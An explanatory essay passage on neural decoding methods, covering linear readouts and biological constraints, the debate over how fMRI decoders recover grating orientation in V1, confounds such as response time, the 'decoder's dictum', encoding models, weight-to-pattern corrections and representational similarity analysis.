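When connections are sparse, it also matters how information is spread across the neurons. Rotating the points in response space changes each neuron's responses but keeps the distances between points the same. An unrestricted linear readout does equally well before and after the rotation, because its weights can rotate too. But a rotation can spread a signal that was strong in five neurons thinly over a thousand. A downstream neuron with 50 inputs might be able to use the original signal but not the rotated one.

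A fitted decoder can also have both positive and negative weights, while a cortical neuron generally either excites all its targets or inhibits them all. Most connections between cortical areas come from excitatory neurons, so their direct weights are positive. With only positive weights, a linear readout of two neurons with activities of 0 or 1 can produce six labellings instead of 14: always yes, always no, copying either neuron, AND, and OR.

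This restriction rules out some of a decoder's most useful operations. In the earlier example of two neurons with the same drift, the readout subtracted the second neuron's activity to cancel the drift. A receiving neuron that both of them excite can't subtract, and can at best give the second one zero weight. The brain can subtract by sending the second neuron's signal through an inhibitory interneuron, but this adds another cell to the path, with its own threshold and dendrites.

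Finally, a neuron has to learn its weights from experience. An experimenter's software has the correct label for every training trial and can adjust all the weights together to reduce the total error. A synapse has access only to the signals that reach it, and the animal may see few examples. The brain's synapses may therefore never learn the best possible weights.

### What one step could mean

Limits on real weights weaken claims that information is explicit in an area, because those claims rely on a linear readout succeeding. Claims that information is only implicit rely on that readout failing, so they are weakened by nonlinear dendrites. In Hung and colleagues' recordings from inferior temporal cortex, nonlinear decoders did little better than linear ones, so dendritic nonlinearity probably matters little for that result. The bigger uncertainty is whether a downstream neuron has suitable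 inputs and weights.

A more realistic definition would count information as one step away if a single receiving neuron could extract it using connections it could plausibly have and weights it could plausibly learn. Under this definition, a weighted sum is one hypothesis about how that neuron combines its inputs. Researchers could test others on the same recordings, for instance by limiting a linear decoder to 50 inputs with positive weights, or giving a decoder a few nonlinear branches. If even the limited linear decoder succeeds on new data, the claim that the information is explicit becomes much stronger. If only the decoder with branches succeeds, the information may still be one step away, depending on which inputs share a branch.

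A two-layer model needs a limit on its number of branches, because with enough branches and unrestricted weights it can approximate practically any function of its inputs. Even object identity in the retina would then count as one step away. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* offers a rough guide to the limit. In the simulations it describes, about 25 NMDA spikes could occur independently in a human layer 2/3 neuron, compared with 14 in a rat neuron. A decoder with 25 branches is still a simplification, but using one assumes much less about what a single neuron can compute than using a decoder with thousands.

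## What can a successful fMRI decoder be picking up?

Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) applies linear readouts to voxels. A voxel's value depends on what its thousands of cells respond to, how those cells are arranged, and blood flow. A decoder can use any of these to tell two conditions apart, a problem that recordings of single neurons mostly avoid. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in V1, where decoders can recover the orientation of a striped pattern even though the voxels seem far too large for that.

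### Decoding orientation from voxels that are too big

Neurons in V1 that prefer the same orientation are grouped in columns, as de Lange and Ekman (2018) explain in *Framing orientation selectivity*. In monkeys, the columns are 0.3 to 0.5 mm wide. A typical fMRI voxel is 3 mm across and contains about 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*. Each voxel should therefore contain roughly equal numbers of neurons preferring each orientation, and respond about equally to all orientations.

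Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, showed four people gratings at eight orientations. They shifted the stripes at random several times a second so that the brightness at any point on the screen did not reveal the orientation. Their decoder had one linear readout per orientation, fitted to 400 voxels from V1 and V2, and it chose the orientation whose readout was highest. Its root-mean-square error ranged from 17.9 to 31.2 degrees across the four people, compared with 52.8 degrees for guessing. Most mistakes were between neighbouring orientations.

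Haynes and Rees (2005), in *Predicting the orientation of invisible stimuli*, reported decoding whether a grating was tilted 45 degrees to the left or right from a single two-second measurement of V1. Accuracy was about 60% with the most selective voxel alone and about 80% with 20 to 50 voxels together. The average activity of V1 did not differ between the two gratings, so comparing averages would have missed the effect.

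Both teams used linear decoders. Kamitani and Tong warned that a nonlinear decoder could compute orientation even from voxels with no orientation preference. To check whether their linear decoder could do this, they gave it the pixels of the gratings, and it performed poorly. It performed well when they first passed the pixels through simulated orientation filters with a threshold. Since the decoder wasn't computing orientation, the voxels must have responded slightly differently to different orientations.

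### Uneven sampling of columns

Both teams favoured the explanation that voxels sample the columns unevenly. Suppose a voxel covers 36 columns, 19 that prefer a left tilt and 17 that prefer a right tilt. If each column's response is 2 for its preferred tilt and 1 for the other, the voxel's total is 55 for a left tilt and 53 for a right tilt. If the noise in this total has a standard deviation of 10, a readout from this voxel alone would be correct only 54% of the time. A readout from 100 such voxels, with opposite weights for those that favour left and those that favour right, would be correct 84% of the time if the noise is independent between voxels.

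Kamitani and Tong simulated 100,000 orientation columns sampled by 100 voxels, and shifted the voxels slightly from trial to trial to imitate small head movements. Decoding was poor when preferred orientation changed in a perfectly regular way from column to column. When they added some randomness to the arrangement, decoding was about as good as with the real data. Haynes and Rees ran a similar simulation using published maps of orientation columns in monkeys, and also found that voxels should have a moderate orientation bias.

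This account made MVPA attractive because it implied that fMRI could detect structure smaller than a voxel. If MVPA worked for orientation columns, it might work for other fine-grained codes throughout the brain. But the simulations showed only that uneven sampling could produce the results, not that it did.

One of Kamitani and Tong's findings gives some reason to doubt that each voxel's bias comes from the exact columns inside it. They fitted decoders on one day and tested them on the same people 31 or 40 days later, and the typical errors rose only from 17.9 to 18.9 degrees and from 21.0 to 21.7 degrees. They estimated that the scans from different days were aligned to within a millimetre, which could still be a shift of two or three columns. If the bias depended on the exact columns, we might expect such a shift to increase the errors more.

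### A large map of orientation preference

Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*, proposed that decoders rely on a pattern much larger than a voxel. V1 contains a map of the visual field, in which neighbouring patches of cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. If each patch responds slightly more to lines that point toward the centre of gaze, then vertical stripes will produce extra activity in the parts of V1 that respond to areas directly above and below the centre, and horizontal stripes will produce it in the parts that respond to areas on the left and right. Even scans with very coarse voxels could detect this difference.

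The researchers showed three people a grating that rotated through 16 orientations every 24 seconds to find each voxel's preferred orientation. In separate scans, they used a rotating pair of wedges to find which part of the visual field each voxel responded to. The preferred orientation tended to match the direction from the centre of gaze to the voxel's part of the visual field, with a correlation of 0.52.

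They then tested whether decoding depended on this map. When they averaged voxels that responded to similar directions from the centre, a decoder could still identify the orientation well above chance, even with only a few large groups, so the map was sufficient for decoding. When they averaged the same number of voxels at random, accuracy fell to chance.

To find out whether it was also necessary, they subtracted from each voxel's response the part that its position on the map predicted:

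| What they removed from the voxel responses | Accuracy (chance is about 6%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| The part predicted by the map | 20% |
| A similar component with the voxels' positions shuffled | 43% |

The remaining 20% is still about three times chance. Freeman and colleagues argued that it came from errors in measuring the map, since two maps of the same brain made on different days never match exactly. When they used one day's position map to remove the map from another day's position data, about as much decodable information remained. This makes their account plausible, but a small contribution from the columns could be hidden in the same remainder. Clifford, Mannion and colleagues (2011) questioned the claim of necessity in a published commentary, *Are coarse-scale orientation maps really necessary for orientation decoding?*

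The earlier teams had looked for a radial bias and found little. Kamitani and Tong divided their voxels into 16 groups by direction from the centre of gaze and gave every group the same average response on every trial. The typical decoding error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees, so most of the information remained. Haynes and Rees found no difference between the parts of their stimulus with radial stripes and the parts with stripes at right angles to the radial direction. Freeman and colleagues think the earlier designs were less suited to revealing a map. Their own design did concentrate the signal at a single rate of repetition, which makes it easier to separate from noise.

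Other researchers had tried to settle the question by filtering all the broad, smooth patterns of activity out of the images. If decoding still worked, the information would seem to come from something finer. Freeman and colleagues applied the same filters to data on where a stimulus was in the visual field and got nearly identical results, even though nobody thinks that decoding position depends on irregular columns. A large map leaves traces at fine scales too, because it has sharp reversals and folds.

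### Evidence that one radial map is not enough

Spirals test the radial account more strictly. The lines of a clockwise and a counter-clockwise spiral can make the same angle with the radial direction everywhere, so a preference for radial lines can't distinguish them. Freeman, Heeger and Merriam (2013) acknowledge in *Coarse-Scale Biases for Spirals and Orientation in Human Visual Cortex* that decoders can nevertheless tell them apart. According to a commentary, *The basis of orientation decoding in human primary visual cortex*, Freeman and colleagues could predict the accuracy of spiral decoding from each voxel's position in the visual field and its coarse orientation preference. So the coarse map might explain spiral decoding too, if it includes preferences other than radial ones.

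Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, argued instead that decoding requires neither maps that extend across V1 nor gratings that have the same orientation everywhere. Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, then examined a small patch of V1 that responds to part of one quarter of the visual field. They found voxels with reliably opposite preferences mixed together, and a decoder could recover orientation from either set. If only a smooth map were involved, voxels in such a patch should have similar preferences. Something finer therefore contributes to decoding, but it doesn't have to be the columns, because blood vessels could also make neighbouring voxels differ, as Kamitani and Tong had pointed out.

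Decoding which eye saw a stimulus provides a different kind of evidence. V1 has columns for each eye, while V2 and V3 do not, so a decoder that depends on these columns should do better in V1. *Spatial scale and distribution of neurovascular signals* reports that decoding was not significantly better there. Broad biases in how each area responds to the two eyes could account for the decoding in all three.

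### The edge of the grating

Both explanations so far assume that the voxels' preferences come from the brain, but Thomas Carlson suggested in 2014 that they might come from the stimulus. He simulated a V1 in which every orientation was equally represented everywhere, and found that a grating's orientation could still be decoded from the responses. The information came from the edges of the window through which the grating appeared, an effect now called vignetting.

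In a simplified example, a voxel contains equal numbers of neurons for every orientation and responds to the very top of a ring-shaped grating, where the outer edge is nearly horizontal. Vertical stripes stop abruptly at this edge, and their ends contain short contours at other orientations, which activate some neurons that prefer tilted lines. Horizontal stripes run parallel to the edge and create no such contours. If the stripes themselves produce a response of 10 in either case and the ends of the vertical ones add 2, the voxel responds more to vertical stripes, which are radial at that location, despite its equal mix of neurons.

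Roth, Heeger and Merriam (2018), in *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex*, used a computational model of V1 to predict how the voxels' preferences would change with the shape of the window, and tested the predictions with fMRI. Voxels preferred radial stripes when the windows were ring-shaped, but preferred stripes at right angles to those when the windows were wedges, whose edges point toward the centre of gaze. A fixed map in the brain would not reverse in this way. They concluded that vignetting can completely determine the orientation preferences that fMRI measures. Heeger and Merriam had also worked on the 2011 study, so they were substantially revising their own explanation.

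The earlier experiments had included precautions against edge effects. Kamitani and Tong chose voxels that responded to the area between 2 and 9 degrees from the centre of gaze, while their grating extended from 1.5 to 10 degrees. Freeman and colleagues repeated their experiment with the edge blurred over 5 degrees and still found a radial map, though the correlation fell to 0.36. Blurring spreads vignetting over a larger area but doesn't remove it, because the contrast of the stripes still changes across the window.

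Vignetting doesn't fully explain orientation decoding either. Wardle, Ritchie and colleagues (2017), in *Edge-Related Activity Is Not Necessary to Explain Orientation Decoding*, mapped how well orientation could be decoded from voxels that responded to different parts of a ring-shaped grating. Decoding worked across the whole ring and was best near the inner edge, but it didn't show the second peak that the edge account had predicted at the outer edge. The published reviews of *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* cite this result as evidence that vignetting is one contributor among several.

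### Where the orientation question stands

In *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) used responses to natural photographs instead of gratings. The responses were measured with a scanner whose magnetic field was more than twice as strong as those used in 2005. They fitted models that calculate a voxel's response from the image, which allowed them to account for vignetting. The voxels still had reliable orientation preferences, which formed a coarse map with a radial bias. The study reports that a constrained model, in which only vignetting could produce a bias, did not explain the radial bias. Close to the centre of gaze, the radial preference was not statistically significant.

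The paper, which describes this as settling a long-standing debate, provides good evidence that fMRI can measure real orientation preferences in human V1 and that a coarse map exists. It doesn't show that decoders in earlier studies relied on that map, since those studies used gratings in windows and vignetting probably helped them. Nor does it rule out the smaller-scale differences that Alink's group found. The inference that started the excitement, from successful decoding to a view of individual columns, has lost the most support.

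Everyone in this debate agrees that V1 neurons are selective for orientation, so the 2005 studies were right that V1 contains information about orientation. But for years nobody knew what their decoders were using, even though V1 is one of the best understood areas of the brain. In a less familiar area, researchers would lack the independent knowledge needed to determine whether the decoder had found the neurons' own code or a side effect of the stimulus.

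### Motion and the wrong ranking of areas

Decoders can also mislead us about which area specialises in something. Area MT (also called V5) is known for processing visual motion. Most of its neurons are selective for the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, which also has no columns for direction. Yet in 2009 Kiley Seymour and colleagues decoded motion direction with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from MT and its neighbours (reported in Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, *Decoding the Brain*, 2017).

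A likely reason that fMRI decoders can read motion direction better from V1 than from MT is a broad bias in how V1 responds to different directions. Helena Wang and colleagues found such a bias in V1, V2 and V3 in 2014, but not in MT. If every neuron in an MT voxel is strongly selective but their preferred directions are evenly mixed, their responses add up to the same total for every direction, and the voxel's signal carries no information about direction. A V1 voxel with weakly selective neurons can be more useful to a decoder if slightly more of them prefer one direction.

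When researchers use fMRI to compare decoding accuracy between areas, they need to be cautious, because accuracy depends on how neurons are arranged as well as on how much information they carry. Seymour and colleagues did not conclude that V1 represents motion better than MT does, and noted that the areas might differ in their underlying architecture.

### Differences in response time

Besides the stimulus and the layout of the cortex, a decoder may pick up differences in how hard people find the conditions of a task. In 2013 Michael Todd, Leigh Nystrom and Jonathan Cohen pointed out that MVPA is unusually sensitive to this problem because of how researchers combine results from different people.

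Suppose four people follow two rules, A and B, for responding to pictures. A brain region doesn't distinguish between the rules, but it stays active until the person responds, so its signal rises by 1 unit for every extra 100 milliseconds the person takes. Two people happen to be slower with rule A and two with rule B. The noise in the signal has a standard deviation of 1 unit.

| Person | Response time, A and B (ms) | Average signal, A and B | A minus B | Decoding accuracy |
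|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700, 600 | 7, 6 | 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 600, 700 | 6, 7 | −1 | 69% |
| 3 | 700, 600 | 7, 6 | 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 600, 700 | 6, 7 | −1 | 69% |
| Average | 650, 650 | 6.5, 6.5 | 0 | 69% |

An ordinary group analysis averages the differences across people, so they cancel and the analysis correctly finds no effect of the rule. A decoder fitted separately to each person is equally accurate whichever rule produces the larger signal, so the accuracies do not cancel when averaged. The region's activity depends only on how long people take to respond, but the group accuracy of 69% looks like evidence that the region represents the rules.

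Balancing the experiment across participants doesn't solve this problem. Suppose one rule is easier to remember because its cue is red. If half the participants get the red cue for rule A and half for rule B, the effect of difficulty cancels out in the average difference between rules, but it can still raise the average decoding accuracy. The example also needs only one voxel, so a decoder's success doesn't establish that information is spread across a pattern. Ritchie and colleagues cite a simulation by Tyler Davis and colleagues (2014) in which an ordinary activation analysis missed a signal that had no pattern across voxels, but a decoder reliably detected it.

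Todd and colleagues found the problem in their own data. A decoder appeared to reveal representations of task rules in the prefrontal cortex, while an ordinary analysis showed nothing. The decoding results disappeared after they used regression to estimate how the signal changed with response time and subtracted that part.

Alexandra Woolgar, Polina Golland and Stefan Bode replied in 2014 with a similar analysis of a different data set. They tried two ways of removing the effect of response time, and neither much changed how well they could decode the rules. So response time can't explain every published result about rules, and researchers have to check each study's data separately. They accepted that MVPA detects more differences and is therefore less specific about their cause, but they argued for more careful designs rather than a return to a less sensitive method.

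Subtracting the effect of response time may also remove the effect of the rule. If a person is slow on nearly every trial with rule A and fast on nearly every trial with rule B, the data can't separate activity related to the rule from activity related to response time. The choice of method can also bias decoding accuracy. In 2019 Lukas Snoek, Steven Miletić and Steven Scholte compared several ways of controlling for confounds in decoding. They found that regressing the confound out of the whole data set before cross-validation could push accuracy below chance. Estimating the regression on the training data alone, and then applying it to the test data, largely avoided this bias. Discarding trials until the conditions matched tended to make accuracy too high.

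Response times can also confound ordinary analyses when most people are slower in the same condition. Jeanette Mumford and colleagues (2024) emphasised that longer neural activity can produce the same fMRI signal as stronger activity, and recommended including response times in the model. Unlike ordinary analyses, decoding can be confounded even when the conditions have identical average response times across the group.

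### When decoding fails but the neurons have the information

If a decoder fails, the neurons may still carry the information. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) tested this directly in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*. Macaques have several small areas, called face patches, where many neurons respond to faces. The monkeys saw photographs of five men from five viewpoints, according to Discover's *Single unit recordings reveal limitations of fMRI MVPA*. This let the researchers compare decoding from voxels with decoding from single neurons in the same species and brain system.

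The viewpoint of a face was easy to decode from both neuron recordings and fMRI. In the patches nearest the front of the brain, neurons carried strong information about the face's identity, but decoders failed to recover it from fMRI. The difference was especially clear in one patch whose neurons carried information about both identity and viewpoint. Decoders recovered viewpoint from that patch's fMRI signal but not identity, so poor measurement of the patch can't explain the failure.

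Dubois and colleagues attributed the result to how the neurons were arranged. Neurons that preferred similar viewpoints tended to be close together, so a voxel's response could reflect their shared preference. Neurons that preferred the same person were only weakly clustered. If a voxel contains equal numbers of neurons preferring each of the five men, its total response is about the same whichever man is shown. The information is lost when the scanner adds up the neurons' activity, and no decoder, linear or nonlinear, can recover it.

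A nonlinear decoder could have solved the XOR example, but here the voxels may not contain information about identity at all. A single neuron that received input from the face patch might still be able to extract identity with a simple weighted sum. An fMRI decoder that performs at chance therefore shows neither that information is implicit in a brain area nor that it is absent.

### The decoder's dictum

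These cases led Ritchie and colleagues to question what they call the decoder's dictum, the main inference that researchers draw from decoding. The dictum is that if a decoder can recover some information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. They define a representation as an internal state that carries information and has a function in the system because of that information. This definition requires more than a correlation and is close to the most demanding of the three levels described earlier.

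They reconstruct the case for the dictum from four premises:

- MVPA detects information that is present in patterns of neural activity.
- If a population of neurons represents something, it must be possible to decode it, because the brain has to do so.
- A representation is a state that carries information in a format that the system can use.
- Linear classifiers are biologically plausible, and similar enough to the brain's own way of decoding to stand in for it.

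The second premise is that represented information is decodable. The dictum requires something closer to the reverse, that decodable information is represented. The fourth premise is supposed to provide this, because if a linear classifier works much as downstream neurons do, those neurons could extract any information the classifier can.

Ritchie and colleagues reject this step. Researchers already distrust nonlinear classifiers because these can extract almost anything and might have little in common with the brain's own readout. But linear classifiers are also "informationally greedy", in the paper's phrase, because they use any difference between the conditions that a weighted sum can pick up, including differences that no neuron uses. A classifier can therefore have the same form as a neuron and still use different information. In the orientation studies, the classifier may have relied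 on the edge of a window or a coarse bias across V1.

How strongly a decoder's success supports the claim that an area represents a variable depends on how often decoders succeed when the area doesn't represent it. Suppose that a decoder works for 90% of the variables that an area represents and for 60% of those it doesn't, and that half of the variables a researcher tests are represented. A success then raises the probability of representation from 50% to only 60%. If the decoder worked for 5% of the variables that the area doesn't represent, a success would raise it to about 95%. Nobody knows the real figures, and they must vary with the method and the experiment. A decoder that generalises to new objects, positions and backgrounds has fewer ways to succeed by accident, so its success is better evidence than that of a decoder tested only on telling two gratings apart.

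It is therefore too strong to say that decoding is never good evidence, and Ritchie and colleagues allow that decoding can support a claim about representation when other evidence also supports it. But their argument is a fair objection to treating decoding alone as strong evidence. Engineers who build brain-machine interfaces decode neural activity to move a cursor or a robotic arm. They will use any signal that works, and they usually draw no conclusions about what the neurons represent. Ritchie and colleagues think that a decoding study in cognitive neuroscience usually has no better grounds for such conclusions.

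The experiment with invisible stimuli is a good test of the dictum. Haynes and Rees hid their gratings by rapidly alternating each one with a mask. Four participants guessed the tilt correctly 50.3% of the time, which is chance, but a decoder applied to V1 reached about 57%. The participants' V1 contained information that they could not use for this judgement. That information might still have affected their brains in other ways, since earlier experiments had found that stripes too fine to see can alter how people perceive later ones. Whether V1 "represented" the hidden tilt depends on whether such effects count as use, which the decoder's accuracy can't determine.

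### Two defences of the dictum

Scientists sometimes reply to this kind of criticism that no careful researcher makes the inference. Ritchie and colleagues answer by quoting influential papers. Kamitani and Tong proposed extending their method to "many types of mental content". Hung and colleagues wrote that their approach could characterise the information represented in a cortical area. In 2007 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Peter Bandettini defined decoding as reading out representational content. These examples show that the language is common, though some authors may have meant "represent" in the weaker sense of carrying information.

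Some decoding studies don't rely on the dictum. In a second experiment, Kamitani and Tong superimposed two gratings and asked people to attend to one of them. A decoder fitted to single gratings identified the attended one almost 80% of the time. The picture was the same whichever grating people attended to, so attention must have changed the activity in visual cortex. The decoder serves only as a sensitive detector of this change, so the conclusion holds whether the voxels' preferences come from columns, from a map or from the edges of the stimulus. Stephenie Harrison and Frank Tong (2009) similarly decoded an orientation from early visual areas while people held it in mind, which is evidence that these areas take part in short-term memory.

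Another defence restricts the dictum to the area with the best decoding, but an area can have the highest accuracy simply because its neurons are arranged in a way that suits the scanner. The restricted rule agrees with other methods on object category, which is usually easier to decode from inferior temporal cortex than from early visual areas. But given the motion results, it would wrongly assign motion to V1 ahead of MT. It would also treat poor decoding as evidence against representation, which the face patches show is a mistake.

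A third option is to require that the decoder's output also predict people's behavior. Ritchie and colleagues argue that this helps but is not enough, for reasons discussed in a later section.

### Who reads the code?

In 2019, the neuroscientist Romain Brette made a broader criticism of the whole idea of neural coding. A code needs someone who can read it. The brain has only the neural activity, so when researchers say that neurons encode a variable, the only reader known to have the key is usually the experimenter, who chose the variable, controlled everything else and recorded which stimulus caused which response.

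Suppose a neuron that prefers vertical lines fires at 20 spikes per second both for a vertical line at half contrast and for a slightly tilted line at full contrast. In an experiment where every line has the same contrast, a decoder can estimate the tilt from the firing rate. An animal outside the laboratory doesn't know the contrast in advance, so the same rate could mean either line. The code that the experimenter found depends on the contrast being fixed, and the neuron's activity doesn't provide that information.

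Researchers can deal with this ambiguity by recording more neurons and testing the readout at contrasts it wasn't fitted to, much as they test object readouts on new positions and sizes. But the experimenter still supplies the labels used to fit the weights.

A defender of neural coding could answer that downstream neurons don't need labels or any knowledge of what the activity means. They only need connections that turn the activity into suitable behaviour, which evolution or learning from rewards could provide. That seems a good answer in principle, but the defender then has to show that those connections exist, and a decoder fitted by an experimenter doesn't show this.

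## Are encoding models a better test than decoding models?

A decoder can succeed by finding one difference between conditions and ignoring everything else the neurons do. An encoding model predicts neural activity from the stimulus and has to account for the whole response, which makes it a better test of theories about how the brain computes its responses. But most encoding models also rely on weighted sums, so they have their own criterion of explicitness and share some of the decoder's weaknesses.

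### Predicting the whole response

*Encoding and decoding in fMRI* (Naselaris, Kay and colleagues, 2010) calls encoding and decoding complementary operations, but their direction matters for a theory of perception. Light reaches the eye before V1 responds, so an encoding model runs in the same direction as the brain, and its steps can serve as a hypothesis about the brain's steps. A decoder that maps V1 activity back to the stimulus runs in the opposite direction. Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude that decoding reveals the products of the brain's computation but not the process.

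An encoding model's score also shows how much of the predictable response the model fails to explain. Suppose half of the variance in a voxel's responses is noise, which differs between presentations of the same picture. No model can predict that half, so the noise ceiling is 50%, and a model that explains 30% of the total variance explains three fifths of the predictable variance. A decoder that tells cats from dogs with 90% accuracy gives no comparable figure, because the activity that separates them might be a tiny part of the population's activity. Encoding models also helped in the dispute over orientation in V1, where models that calculated responses from the actual image revealed the effect of the grating's edges.

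Researchers can also turn an encoding model into a decoder. If the model gives the probability p(r | s) of a response r to each possible stimulus s, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each stimulus:

p(s | r) ∝ p(r | s) × p(s)

Suppose a model predicts that two voxels will respond at (4, 1) to a cat and (2, 3) to a dog, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The measured response is (3.5, 1.5). Its squared distance is 0.5 from the cat prediction and 4.5 from the dog prediction, so the response is e² (about 7.4) times as likely for a cat as for a dog. If the two animals are equally common, the probability of a cat is 88%. Naselaris and colleagues explain how to build such Bayesian decoders from models of single voxels.

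These decoders can identify stimuli that weren't used in the fitting. In 2008, Kendrick Kay and colleagues fitted encoding models to two people's responses to 1,750 photographs. They then measured responses to 120 new photographs and, for each response, picked the photograph whose predicted activity matched it best. They picked the right photograph 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other, while guessing would be right less than 1% of the time.

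A decoder's output depends partly on p(s), the last term in Bayes' rule. If dogs were ten times as common as cats in the example above, a dog would be more likely given the same measurement. Decoders that reconstruct a picture from brain activity often assume that the picture looks like a natural photograph, and this assumption can fill in details. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that a realistic reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the brain region encoded all the detail in it.

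Decoding is still a good choice if the question is only whether information is present. A decoder can cancel noise that voxels share, while an encoding model fitted to each voxel separately ignores that shared noise and may miss a weak effect. A decoder is also tested on new data, so wrong assumptions about the noise lower its accuracy and make a false discovery less likely.

A theory of how the brain computes needs stronger evidence than better-than-chance prediction. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe a "single-model-significance fallacy", in which researchers treat such prediction as support for the particular model that achieved it. Even a bad model with many fitted weights can predict some of the variance. The useful evidence comes from comparing several models on the same data.

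### What is explicit in the model?

Most encoding models have two stages. The first computes features from the stimulus, such as the amount of edge at each orientation, and may be highly nonlinear. The second predicts the activity of each neuron or voxel as a weighted sum of those features. This second stage is a linear readout, but it tests whether brain activity is linearly decodable from the model's features rather than the other way around.

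A complex cell in V1 might respond at 1 to a light stripe, 1 to a dark stripe in the same place, and 0 to a uniform grey screen. If x is the contrast (1 for light, −1 for dark and 0 for grey), a linear model predicts a response of wx + b. To fit both stripes, w + b and −w + b must both equal 1, so w is 0 and b is 1, and the model wrongly predicts a response of 1 to the grey screen. A linear model can fit all three responses if the contrast is first split into two features, one equal to x when x is positive and the other equal to −x when x is negative, each zero otherwise. Adding these features gives 1 for either stripe and 0 for the grey screen, matching the cell's responses.

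The two features contain no more information than the contrast x, but the cell's response is explicit in the features and only implicit in x. An encoding model may therefore fail because its features have the right information in the wrong format, much as a decoder may fail because the neurons do.

The linear step stands for a downstream neuron in decoding, but according to Kriegeskorte and Douglas it can stand for the measurement in encoding, because an electrode array samples some of the neurons and a voxel roughly averages many of them. This justification assumes that the model's features differ from the brain's only by sampling and mixing, but it requires no assumption about dendrites or about what the next area can read.

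### A large weight on a sensor with no signal

A decoder's weights are a poor guide to where the information is, as the example of two drifting neurons showed. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a way to correct them. In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal of interest plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the disturbance:

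x1 = s + d

x2 = d

The best decoder has weights (1, −1), because x1 − x2 = s. Both sensors get weights of the same size, although the second contains none of the signal. Suppose s and d are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. The first sensor alone has a correlation of only 0.45 with the signal, but the two together recover it perfectly. The second sensor is therefore useful to the decoder, but a map of the weights would mislead a surgeon deciding which tissue to spare. The map could also miss tissue that matters, since a sensor that contains the signal can get a small weight.

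The correction converts the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly each sensor expresses the decoded signal:

A = Σx W Σŝ⁻¹

Each column of W contains the weights of one readout, Σx is the covariance matrix of the sensors, and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the readouts' outputs. With a single readout, the formula gives the covariance of each sensor with the output, divided by the output's variance. In the example, the rows of Σx are (5, 4) and (4, 4), and the output's variance is 1:

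- The first sensor's value is 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1.
- The second sensor's value is 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0.

The corrected pattern (1, 0) correctly places the signal in the first sensor only. Haufe and colleagues also give a case in which the sensor without the signal gets twice the weight of the sensor with it, and the formula again gives that sensor a value of zero in the pattern.

The correction turns a decoder into a simple encoding model. When researchers fit the decoder by ordinary least squares, the corrected pattern is proportional to the covariance between each sensor and the labels, which they can calculate one sensor at a time without a decoder. The pattern also reflects any signal the decoder used, so if people's hearts beat faster in one condition and the decoder uses this, the pattern will show which sensors record the heartbeat.

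### Features that can replace each other

The weights of an encoding model are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a voxel that responds only to faces. A model with no face feature might still predict the voxel's response from a combination of other features that tend to occur with faces, and those features would get large weights. The weights also depend on the fitting method. If two features are identical, ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, divides the weight equally between them, while the LASSO, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other.

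Looking only at the model's overall score doesn't avoid this problem, because different sets of features can produce the same score. Suppose one model describes animals by leg length f1 and body length f2, and another describes them by g1 = f1 + f2 and g2 = f1 − f2, which are roughly size and shape. A voxel response of 3f1 + f2 equals 2g1 + g2. Whatever weights the first model uses, the second can make identical predictions for every animal, including new ones. A penalty on squared weights doesn't help, because the sum of squares in the second model is always half that in the first, so doubling the strength of the second model's penalty makes the two fits identical.

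Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for concluding from a model's success that the brain encodes the model's particular features. In this example, we can't tell from the data whether the voxel responds to legs and bodies or to size and shape. The same is true of any two sets of features when one is a rotation of the other.

A penalty helps distinguish models in other cases, because it adds a prediction about how strongly the brain represents each feature. *Representational models* tested this in three simulated experiments, in which the researchers knew which model had generated the data. Without a penalty, they identified the right model most often when they kept only two, three or five features. Their accuracy fell as they added more, and was at chance once there were enough features to fit any set of responses to the conditions. With a penalty, extra features improved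 the comparison.

### Comparing distances instead of fitting weights

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with a brain without fitting a weight for every feature. Researchers calculate the distance between the population responses to each pair of stimuli and put the results in a table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. They do the same with the model's features and check whether the two tables are similar. Because the tables have one row per stimulus rather than per neuron, researchers can use them to compare a monkey with a person or with an artificial network.

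The distances are closely related to linear decodability. Suppose two stimuli evoke average responses a distance δ apart, and the noise is Gaussian, independent between neurons, and has the same standard deviation σ in each. The accuracy of the best linear readout in distinguishing the two stimuli then depends only on δ/σ. It is 84% when the ratio is 2 and 98% when the ratio is 4.

For labels that group several stimuli, *Representational models* uses a matrix G. To get its entry Gik, multiply the responses to stimuli i and k neuron by neuron, add up the products, and divide by the number of neurons. The squared distance, also divided by the number of neurons, is

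dik = Gii − 2Gik + Gkk

If f lists the label of each stimulus, the quality of the best linear readout of that label depends on fᵀGf. When half the stimuli have the label 1 and the other half −1, this quantity is the total squared distance between stimuli with different labels, minus the total between stimuli with the same label. The table illustrates this with the XOR example, using squared distances that are not divided by the number of neurons.

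| Pair of responses | Labels | Neurons 1 and 2 | With neuron 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | Same | 2 | 3 |
| 10 and 01 | Same | 2 | 2 |
| 00 and 10 | Different | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 01 | Different | 1 | 1 |
| 11 and 10 | Different | 1 | 2 |
| 11 and 01 | Different | 1 | 2 |
| Different minus same | | 0 | 1 |

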